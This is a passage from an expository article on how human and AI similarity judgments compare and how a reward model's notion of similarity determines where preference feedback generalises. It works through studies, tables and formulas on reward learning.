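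A single score doesn't show what people and models disagree about, so Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind the choices. They compared the 4.7 million human judgments with 20 million simulated odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, on photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For each set of choices, they used the same method to fit a list of numbers to each object. The method allows no negative numbers and keeps most values at zero, so each position in the list, called a dimension, tends to stand for a recognizable property. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the model.

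Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, labelled each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while the model's were mainly visual or mixed, which Mahner and colleagues call a visual bias. Four other networks showed the same tendency, and a check that used text embeddings instead of raters gave the same result.

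The RSA correlation between people and VGG-16 was 0.55. A few dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could differ in content. For example, the model's animal dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. People and the model also often rejected the same object because of different properties. These cases count as agreement in odd-one-out accuracy, although people and the model could choose differently on a new triplet where those properties no longer occur together.

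In the Max Planck Society's announcement of the study, *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner says the difference affects how much people can trust AI systems. The study didn't test trust or reliability, and its main model is more than a decade old. CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the image classifiers, so later models that learn from pictures and language may differ less from people.

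### Asking a model to compare pictures

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can rate the similarity of two pictures directly. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (October 2025), Sanders, Dickson and colleagues asked several such models to rate all 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. For comparison, they computed distances between the photographs' embeddings from CLIP-style encoders and ordinary image classifiers. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings or distances into an eight-dimensional space.

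They tested the spaces in two ways. First, they rotated and stretched each space to fit human dimensions such as lightness, grain size and shininess, and correlated the positions. Second, they predicted how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten types after training, using Nosofsky's exemplar model. In that model, the chance of putting a rock in a category depends on its total similarity to the examples already learned, and similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law.

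| Source of the space | Mean correlation with human dimensions | Variance in sorting explained (%) | With extra dimensions and weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| CLIP-style encoder | 0.65 | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 0.54 | 55.0 | 84.0 |

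Similarity spaces built from GPT-4o's and Llama 4's ratings predicted how people sorted rocks better than the space built from people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models give a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human space is very noisy. Another possibility is that the models recognize types of rock and rate two rocks of the same type as alike. That would help predict how people sort the rocks even if the rocks looked less alike to people.

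For the last column, Sanders and colleagues added five more human-rated dimensions and let the exemplar model weight every dimension freely. GPT-4o's lead over the human space then shrank to less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions best on average but predicted sorting much worse than Llama 4, so the best model depends on the test. These results cover only one kind of object. Even GPT-4o's correlation for red-green hue was only 0.32 in an eight-dimensional space, though it rose to 0.80 with ten dimensions.

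### Embeddings of words, pictures and sentences

The Aligned Machine benchmark tests the kind of embedding models that search engines and recommender systems use. Li, Groos and Bent took words from an existing vocabulary list, paired them at random and found a picture for each word. They recruited 115 people through social media, and each person made 25 choices between two pairs. Some comparisons used only words, some only pictures, and some matched words with pictures.

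Seven text models agreed with people on 57 to 69% of the word comparisons, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored highest. Five multimodal models, which embed words and pictures in one space, averaged 52 to 57% agreement across the three kinds of comparison. All five did best on pictures alone (59 to 64%), less well on words with pictures (52 to 56%) and worst on words alone, where some fell below 50%.

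The multimodal models predicted people's choices barely better than chance, but on many of these comparisons, people also agreed with each other barely more often than chance. When exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they agreed in 52.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.056 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For comparisons with exactly three judgments, a similar measure was 0.077. Nearly all the comparisons with two judgments must have mixed words and pictures, because the mixed group had only 917 judgments for 672 comparisons, while the other two groups had about ten judgments per comparison. So on mixed comparisons, the models predicted a person's choice about as well as another person would.

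People agreed more when the comparison used only words or only pictures. For comparisons with at least 11 judgments, the average variance was 0.20, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28 (0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20). With that split, a model that always chose the majority answer would match about 72% of individual choices. Li and colleagues define agreement as a match with a participant's choice, so the best text model's 69% could be close to the ceiling. The multimodal models' weakness on words is stronger evidence of a gap, because text models did much better on the same comparisons.

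Random pairing probably explains much of the human disagreement. When the items in each pair have little in common, people may each judge by a different property. The result is better evidence of how much people agree on arbitrary comparisons than of how they would judge two answers to the same question.

The standard tests for sentences use human ratings of how similar two sentences are. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) used nine sets of these ratings. It computed the cosine between a model's representations of the two sentences in each pair, then the rank correlation between the cosines and the human ratings. Larger models generally scored slightly lower than smaller ones. This may be because the method averages the final layer, while larger models may encode more of the meaning in middle layers. The choice of layer can therefore affect which model seems more human-like.

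### Asking language models directly

A researcher can also ask a language model in words to judge similarity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an early study in which Du and colleagues compared the odd-one-out judgments of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the 1,854 THINGS objects. They derived a space of 66 dimensions from each set of judgments. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, and their spaces aligned strongly with the human one.

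Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found a larger gap across 77 models with downloadable weights. They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human space as closely as possible. Their score, R², is the share of variation in the human positions that the fitted positions account for.

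The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 0.49, and several others scored below 0.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models that score much lower on standard tests of ability. FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed embedding, did notably well. The human and model spaces were built with different methods, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because both methods gave almost identical spaces (R² of 0.99) when applied to the same human judgments.

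Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of the score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.10 before it and 0.46 after, and Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that this training brings a model's representations closer to people's. But a model that doesn't understand the request will give partly random answers, which produce a poor similarity space whatever the model encodes. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering the question better rather than from a change in what it treats as alike.

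A few models were available at several stages of training. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.30 at first, 0.39 after training on example answers, 0.41 after DPO and 0.41 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Over the same stages, the 7B version rose from 0.18 to 0.35 to 0.36, then fell to 0.24. So DPO did not make these two models' stated similarities less like people's, at least for everyday objects.

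Larger models scored higher on average, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and score, but size explained no additional variation in scores once the analysis included the other features. Given this result and those for image models and sentence embeddings, size is a poor guide to how closely a model matches human similarity judgments.

Models also matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and worse on words with several meanings. The main findings held for 213 emotion words. However, none of the tests described so far uses actions or chatbot answers, the things overseers usually judge.

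The choice of measure for comparing two spaces mattered less here, since RSA and another standard measure ranked the models in nearly the same order as R², with correlations of at least 0.97. The choice matters more when one measure compares individual judgments and the other compares the pattern among them. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people fairly well on surface-level similarity but substantially less well by RSA. GPT-4 matched people best. In the second of two studies, RSA correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang improved to between 0.55 and 0.75, still below the agreement between people.

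### What a model says and what it encodes

When a model answers a question about similarity, its answer may not reflect the distances between its own representations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the two in eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns:

1. They gave the model a noun and 16 others, and asked for the two most related to it. They repeated this with new sets of 16 until the noun had appeared once with every other noun.
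2. They treated two nouns as similar if the model had chosen much the same words for both.
3. They recorded the model's internal representation of each noun at every layer and computed the cosines.
4. They used RSA to correlate the similarities from steps 2 and 3.

The average correlation was 0.43, and it was 0.18 when the models instead named any five words that a noun brought to mind. The average internal similarities of the other seven models predicted those of the model under test better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.74.

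The match was weakest among close neighbors, the cases that feedback affects most. On average, only one of the five nouns nearest to a given noun inside the model was also among the five nearest according to the model's answers.

Part of the difference is measurement noise, because each trial records only which two words the model chose out of 16, so the similarities in step 2 are rough estimates. A model also has more than one set of internal similarities. The average correlation was 0.46 when Schiekiera and colleagues read the representation of a noun inside the task's own prompt and 0.35 when they averaged it over 50 ordinary sentences. Still, a reward model computes its score from an internal representation, so a developer who only asks the model which answers are alike could miss the similarities that affect the score.

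### Tests built from disagreements

Randomly chosen items are an inefficient way to find such differences, because people and models agree on most of them. Researchers can search instead for controversial stimuli, the items on which two systems disagree most. They compute the answers of two models, or of a model and a set of numbers fitted to human choices, for a large pool of items. They keep the items with the largest disagreement, or alter an image in small steps to widen it. Then they show the items to people and see which system predicts their answers better. In the example with four actions, such a search would drop the three triplets that include the kite and keep the fourth.

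Mahner and colleagues did something close to this. From 10 million random triplets, they picked those where the predicted choices of people and VGG-16 diverged most, then removed one dimension at a time to find which had the most influence on each choice. They used these triplets to explain the differences, not to score the model. Like the triplets in the first section that set wording against opinion, these triplets show what kind of error a system makes, but not how often it makes that error on ordinary cases.

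Model metamers test for differences that people notice but a model doesn't represent. They are named after metamers in color science, which are lights with different spectra that look the same to a person. To make one, a researcher records the model's representation of a photograph at some layer, then adjusts an image of random noise until its representation at that layer is almost the same. If people can't recognize the photograph's subject in the adjusted image, the model has discarded information that they need. A reward model that computed its score from that layer could not easily score the two images differently. Text can have nearly the same effect without any search, as the negated sentence about grant funding in the first section did.

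## How does a model's notion of similarity decide where feedback spreads?

Most of the answers that a reward model has to score differ, slightly or greatly, from the ones people have judged. The arithmetic of training determines how far a judgment carries over to these answers, and for the simplest reward model it is short enough to work through.

### One update to a linear score

Let the score of an output be r = u · h, where h is the output's representation and u is the list of weights in the final layer. Suppose for now that training changes only u and leaves the representations alone. A person prefers an output with representation h⁺ to one with representation h⁻, and gradient descent takes one small step to reduce the logistic loss on that pair:

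1. The loss is −log σ(u · (h⁺ − h⁻)).
2. Its gradient with respect to u is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability that the model gives to the choice the person did not make.
3. A step against the gradient, with learning rate η, changes the weights to u + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻).
4. The score of any third output, with representation h, therefore changes by

Δr = ηg h · (h⁺ − h⁻).

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula. A third output gains if its inner product with the chosen output is larger than with the rejected one, and loses if it is smaller. Nothing else about the third output affects the result, including what a person would think of it.

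The invented coordinates from the first section show the effect. Flying a kite, which involves neither theft nor sweets, goes at (0, 0) in both encodings. With η = 0.1 and a model that starts undecided (g = 0.5), one comparison changes the scores as follows:

| Comparison | Action | Change, overseer's encoding | Change, model's encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly a kite preferred to steal candy | pocket a phone | −0.45 | −0.05 |
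| fly a kite preferred to steal candy | buy candy | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| buy candy preferred to steal candy | pocket a phone | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| buy candy preferred to steal candy | buy candy | 0 | 0 |

When the overseer compares stealing candy with flying a kite, most of the penalty under the model's encoding falls on candy rather than theft. Comparing stealing candy with buying it avoids this, because the candy cancels in h⁺ − h⁻. Phone theft is still penalized only a ninth as much as it would be under the overseer's encoding, but more comparisons of this kind would make up the difference, since the two actions differ only in theft. The choice of pairs can therefore compensate for part of a similarity mismatch.

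The same formula shows how much training on a pair changes the gap between that pair's own scores. Replacing h with h⁺ − h⁻ shows that the gap grows by ηg times the squared distance between the two representations. If one pair is a tenth as far apart as another, its gap moves a hundredth as much, even when the model is equally wrong about both. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, grouped pairs by the size of the model's error and found that, within each group, updates grew with distance. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the pairs that were closest together and produced the weakest updates were about reasoning, where a single wrong step may separate a correct solution from a useless one.

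Xie and colleagues then divided each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average. This raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in some tests. Because they changed only the weighting, the gain is evidence that distance was limiting learning, although the new weights also gave reasoning pairs a larger share of the training.

DPO spreads the same feedback differently. Its scores come from probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so the update also depends on whether two answers use the same tokens. If they don't, a close match in representation can even lower the third answer's score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. Reward models with a linear scoring layer ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while those that used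 token probabilities ranked only about 2% correctly.

Both kinds of model started from the same language models and used the same data and loss, so the difference came from how they computed the score. The experiment used only four agreeing and four disagreeing answers, which exaggerates the effect. In larger tests, the models with a scoring layer still handled paraphrases and translations better, but the others did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

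### What many judgments add up to

Training repeats such steps over many judgments, whose effects overlap. Wynn and colleagues analyse the combined result for a learner that receives numerical scores and uses kernel regression. Its prediction for a new action is

ŷ = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the scores that the overseer gave, K contains the similarities among the scored actions, and k* contains the new action's similarity to each of them. Without K⁻¹, this would be a sum of the old scores weighted by similarity. The inverse corrects for repetition, so that two penalties for nearly the same act don't count as two separate lessons.

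Suppose the overseer gives each of two actions a score of −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself (its variance, in statistical terms), and they have a similarity of 0.2 to each other (their covariance). If a new action has similarity c to both, the formula becomes

ŷ = c(−1 − 1) / (1 + 0.2).

With c = 0.6, the prediction is −1.0, as bad as the penalised actions. With c = 0.1, it is about −0.17, close to the 0 the learner predicts without relevant information. If the overseer's value for c is 0.6 and the model's is 0.1, five-sixths of the penalty does not carry over.

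An equally large error in the similarity between scored actions changes the prediction less. If the model puts the similarity of the two penalised actions at 0.7 instead of 0.2, its prediction for the new action with c = 0.6 is 0.6 × (−2) / 1.7, or −0.71. This is off by 0.29, compared with 0.83 for the error in c. The error in c has a larger effect because c multiplies the whole prediction, while the similarity between scored actions only determines how much they repeat each other.

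The algebra extends to n penalised actions that all have similarity p to each other:

ŷ = −nc / (1 + (n − 1)p).

(Wynn and colleagues give a different general formula, which doesn't reduce to their own two-action case.) A small error in p still matters less than the same error in c, provided that the prediction is no more extreme than the penalties. The formula also shows that adding penalties of the same kind helps little. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.2, ten penalties give a prediction of −0.36, and an unlimited number would give only −0.5.

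Wynn and colleagues link these errors to representational alignment. If the entries of two similarity matrices have the same average and the same standard deviation s, and correlate at ρ, the typical gap between matching entries is s√(2(1 − ρ)). Even at ρ = 0.94, the correlation in the previous section's four-action example, the gap is 0.35s, about a quarter of its size when the matrices are uncorrelated.

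For simplicity, these results assume that the new action is equally similar to every scored action, and that the scored actions are equally similar to each other. They also assume that the entries of each matrix vary independently, although real similarities constrain one another (two actions that are both very close to a third can't be far apart). The representations are assumed to stay fixed, and feedback to consist of scores rather than choices. Wynn and colleagues define error as the difference between the learner's prediction and the one it would have made with the overseer's similarities. This definition assumes that the overseer's similarities lead to the overseer's values, which may not be true.

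### Fifty actions and ten human values

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. They built an ideal similarity matrix from the scores that the learner had to discover, then corrupted it to varying degrees. Across more than 2,300 runs, corruption lowered rewards and led to more immoral choices, which was nearly guaranteed because the ideal matrix contained the answers. The more informative result is that, below some level of alignment, learners did worse than one that used no similarities at all.

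They then collected human judgments of 50 short actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", which they adapted from a dataset of moral scenarios. They recruited 400 people online. Half rated how similar the actions were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, such as morality, fairness or popularity. They also obtained similarities from sixteen embedding models and four versions of GPT. The rank correlations between the models' similarities and the human ones were low, from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest.

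Each run of the experiment went as follows:

1. The learner received one model's similarity matrix as its kernel and could choose among 25 of the 50 actions.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, the program offered it ten actions at random.
3. The learner chose by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score for each action from the current predictions and takes the action with the highest draw. Uncertain actions therefore get an occasional try.
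4. The learner received the action's average human rating, plus a little noise, and updated its predictions. A choice counted as bad if the rating was below 50.
5. In a second phase, the learner chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

The table shows how closely a model's alignment with people tracked the results, over 100 runs per model. The first two numeric columns use alignment over all pairs of actions. The last two cover the new actions and use alignment over only the pairs named in the heading.

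| Value | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions, pairs of training actions | Average score on new actions, training-to-new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
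| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

For nine of the ten values, better-aligned similarity judgments were associated with better choices among new actions. For these nine, as the algebra predicts, alignment on pairs of one training action and one new action mattered more than alignment on pairs of training actions. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because how hard an action is depends on who is doing it.

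The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners whose similarity judgments better matched people's made more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer very bad ones.

These correlations alone don't establish cause, because the 20 models also differ in size, training and general quality, and several are closely related. Most of the correlations have reported p-values below 0.0001. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 could not be that significant, so the tests probably treated every run as a separate observation.

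Two further experiments changed only the similarity matrix, and both showed that similarity affects the outcome for this kind of learner. In one, Wynn and colleagues blended each model's matrix with the human one, and performance improved for every model as the human share grew. In the other, they compared the human matrix with one based on the number of characters in each description. Learners rewarded for morality made 38 bad choices in 1,000 steps with the human matrix and 594 with the length matrix. On new actions, they made 18 with the human matrix and 438 with the length matrix.

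It is less clear which part of human similarity judgments reduces bad choices. People who compare a list of fair and unfair acts may judge similarity partly by fairness, in which case the human matrix already contains some information about which acts are fair. The results fit this explanation. On new actions, replacing the length matrix with the human one cut bad choices from 430 to 3 for fairness but only from 578 to 398 for enjoyability.

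Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models choose actions from a written list of past rewards. Alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.10) and with immoral choices (−0.16). Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so the task was too easy to show how much similarity matters for modern chatbots.

### When a person and a robot use different features

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem using features instead of a kernel. A person observes a scene o_H, turns it into the features that matter for the task, φ_H(o_H), and judges it by a reward function of those features, r_H(φ_H(o_H)). The robot has its own observations o_R and features φ_R(o_R), and learns a reward function of those features. The person's corrections depend on φ_H, but the learning algorithm treats them as if they depended on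 φ_R. Suppose someone corrects a robot's arm to keep a coffee mug upright. If the robot has no feature for the mug's orientation, the algorithm has to attribute the correction to something else, such as the mug's distance from a laptop.

Their measure of alignment is

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(Φ_R).

F is a linear map from the robot's features to the person's, and the sum is the total remaining error over all situations. The last term penalises representations with more dimensions, because features irrelevant to the task make spurious correlations more likely.

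In the candy example, the remaining error is zero because tripling the model's theft number and dividing its sweets number by three gives the overseer's coordinates exactly. By this measure, the model's representation contains all the necessary information, yet a single penalty for stealing candy still spreads mainly to buying it. We can use linear recovery to tell whether a learner could eventually find the right scoring rule, but we need the kernel to predict which rule it will favor when it has little feedback.

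Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and concluded that representations with more built-in structure align better but require more human effort. They made their case through a formal argument and a review, and did not measure how much harm misalignment causes.

### Which differences the comparisons cover

How much feedback a learner needs depends on what the compared outputs differ in. Comparisons between stealing and buying candy contain no information about whether sweets are good or bad, because the sweets cancel. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity:

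λ = min over f, g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

f and g are any two different scoring rules the learner could adopt, and Δf is the score gap that f gives to a pair. The numerator measures how much the rules disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the outputs that matter later. If connectivity is close to zero, two rules can agree about almost all the training data and still rank new outputs differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learner's error that is proportional to 1/λ.

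For a linear score, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the compared outputs differ in the direction where they differ least. In the model's encoding, stealing and buying candy differ by 1 in theft and 0 in sweets, so comparisons of this kind alone have a connectivity of 0. Suppose half the comparisons are instead between buying candy and flying a kite, which differ by 3 in sweets. The average squared difference is then 0.5 for theft and 4.5 for sweets, and the connectivity is the smaller of the two, 0.5. (This assumes that later outputs vary equally and independently in both features, with a variance of 1.)

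Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on real data by training four linear scoring layers on fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, taking the correct answers from a strong reward model. The margin is the typical gap between the learned scores.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
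|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in many other ways. HH-RLHF also has slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though its connectivity is almost four times as high.

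A simulation gives more direct evidence, because it kept the target scores fixed and varied only how the program drew the pairs. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity also depends on the learner's representations, so a dataset can cover every difference the model encodes well and still miss one that matters to the overseer.

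### Distances inside trained reward models

A fixed encoder's similarities come from earlier training, but a reward model's may also reflect the preferences it has learned. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) correlated the distance between pairs of answers' final representations with the difference between their scores. The correlations were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.71 in three reward models.

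The high correlations are partly built in, since a linear score can't differ much between close representations. But distant representations can still get the same score if they differ only in directions that the scoring layer ignores. The correlations therefore suggest that much of the distance between answers lies along directions that affect the score. They don't show that people would judge the same answers to be similar.

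Li and colleagues also tested whether these distances are useful in reinforcement learning. A language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers moved each answer's score towards the scores of the answers closest to it in the reward model's representation. In one experiment, this raised the language model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test judged by GPT-4.1, from 51.5% to 57.8%.

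Shuffling the representations among the answers, so that each answer got the wrong neighbors, lowered performance below that of ordinary training. Using the language model's own representations instead of the reward model's gave a smaller improvement. These comparisons are closer to causal evidence than the correlations are, because only the neighbors changed. They show that feedback helps more when it spreads between the right neighbors, at least as judged by another AI system. The method also makes training depend more on the reward model's notion of similarity, so it would spread errors too where that notion is wrong.

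### When training also changes the representations

The main objection to this account is that developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer, so the similarities change along with the scores. For a single small update, this changes which similarity matters but not the form of the result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the general formula for language models, in which the effect on an input x′ of training on x contains the factor

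K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ,

where z is the model's raw output and ∇z is its derivative with respect to all the trainable parameters. Researchers call this factor the empirical neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same small changes to the parameters would change the outputs for both in much the same way. When training changes only a linear scoring layer, the derivative of the score is the representation h itself, and the kernel becomes the inner product used above. When it changes the whole network, the cosine between two embeddings is only a rough guide to how feedback spreads.

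The kernel can change over many updates, though how much varies in practice. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and found that training often behaved as if the kernel were fixed when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel stayed fairly stable when a network learned to recognize handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier work by Ren and Sutherland that supports a weaker claim, that the kernel may change but the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. That is enough to predict which outputs a piece of feedback affects most, but not by how much.

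A fixed kernel is a less accurate guide to a model's exact predictions. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for moving its parameters away from their starting values. They compared its predictions with those of a version with a fixed kernel. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the strongest penalty cut the movement of the parameters from 2.52 to 0.29. The gap between the two versions' predictions fell only from 2.79 to 1.71, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. With a very weak penalty, the gap was 3.40, larger than with no penalty.

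Razin and colleagues provide the best evidence that the simple formula remains useful when training also changes the model's representations. They derived it for fixed representations but trained every parameter in their experiments, and the reward models generalized to paraphrases as the formula predicts. Their largest model had eight billion parameters, and a much larger model trained for a long time could depart further from the formula.

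The objection therefore limits the theory but does not overturn it. A model's initial similarities probably determine where feedback spreads early in training and in short runs, and predict it less well as the representations change. These changes could reduce a mismatch or make it worse, and a stable kernel can preserve a bad notion of similarity as easily as a good one. The closest evidence on the direction of change comes from the two OLMo 2 models in the previous section, but it concerns everyday objects rather than the answers on which the models trained.

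## What happens when a reward model draws coarser or finer distinctions than the overseer?

A reward model draws too coarse a distinction when it gives nearly the same score to answers that people tell apart. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that are identical except that the correct one has the word "superposition" where the wrong one has "entanglement". One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores predict that people would choose the correct sentence barely more than half the time.

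A reward model draws too fine a distinction when it gives different scores to things that people find equivalent. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the same recording of a robot under two wordings of its goal. The model gave the robot 1 out of 5 when the goal was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 when it was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

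### What a coarse representation loses

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart work out what different levels of detail cost. They suppose that many annotators compare answers, and that each one follows the Bradley-Terry formula with scores of their own. For any pair, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other. A reward model that scores answers from a representation φ predicts q = σ(Δr) instead, where Δr is the difference between its two scores. The logistic loss is lowest when q equals p for every pair. A reward model's excess loss above that minimum is the average of

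D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart.

Now let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that φ cannot distinguish from the one in question. The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = E[D(p‖p̃)] + E[D(p̃‖q)].

The part with p and p̃ is the embedding loss, which comes from giving different answers the same representation. The part with p̃ and q is the agreement cost, which measures how badly a single set of scores fits the averaged preferences. The split works because log(p/q) = log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q). The reward model must give the same q to all pairs that φ cannot distinguish, so only their average affects the agreement cost.

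Dong, Yu and Poupart illustrate the split with three answers, A, B and C. Annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This can happen even when every annotator is consistent. If one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, each of those choices gets two votes out of three.

The answers have two features each, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1).

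- **A coarse representation keeps only the first feature.** A and C become identical. B usually loses to A and usually beats C, so against the merged pair its averaged preference p̃ is 1/2, and p̃ for A against C is 1/2 as well. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is 0. The embedding loss is D(2/3‖1/2), or about 0.057 per comparison.
- **A fine representation keeps both features.** All three answers are distinct, so the embedding loss is 0. To fit a preference of 2/3, the scores of two answers must differ by log 2, or 0.69. Going round the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the differences would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences between any fixed scores add up to 0. The best the reward model can do is give all three the same score, at an agreement cost of 0.057.

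The extra detail moved the loss from one part to the other and left the total unchanged. Extra detail helps much more when annotators agree. If 90% of them prefer the sentence with "superposition", a representation that merges it with the wrong sentence adds D(0.9‖0.5), or 0.37, to the loss per comparison, while one that separates them adds nothing.

### Disagreement is a different problem

The loss of agreement in the example comes from annotators who want different things, so it is not a similarity error. With a single annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a representation that separates all the answers can bring both parts of the excess loss to zero. Changing what the model treats as alike will not help with the three annotators above, because no single score can satisfy them all. The coarse representation only hides their disagreement by averaging over it.

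Dong, Yu and Poupart also prove a general lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ ℓ²P.

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², and P is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which each preference exceeds one half by at least δ. The multiplier is ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), so stronger cycles count for more. If a representation gains detail without losing any distinction it already made, e cannot rise. P tends to rise, since cycles appear that averaging had concealed, although the proof covers only a lower bound on P. (The version for DPO has 8e in place of 2e, which cannot be right in general. The coarse representation above would then have to cost at least 0.22 per comparison.)

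The lower bound does not establish their conclusion that both very small and very large representations can be worse than one in between. A detailed representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one by giving equal scores to the answers that the coarser one merges, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, extra detail never raises the lowest total loss a reward model can reach.

In their experiments, the total of embedding loss and agreement cost was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They used joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and people's judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), and represented the items with standard sentence encoders at varying numbers of dimensions. On all three datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Perfect fitting rules out an intermediate minimum when representations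 only gain detail, so the later rise in the total probably reflects how they fitted the scores or built the representations. In the DPO tests, for example, they left the language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group of merged answers, so they did not refit the scores as the groups changed.

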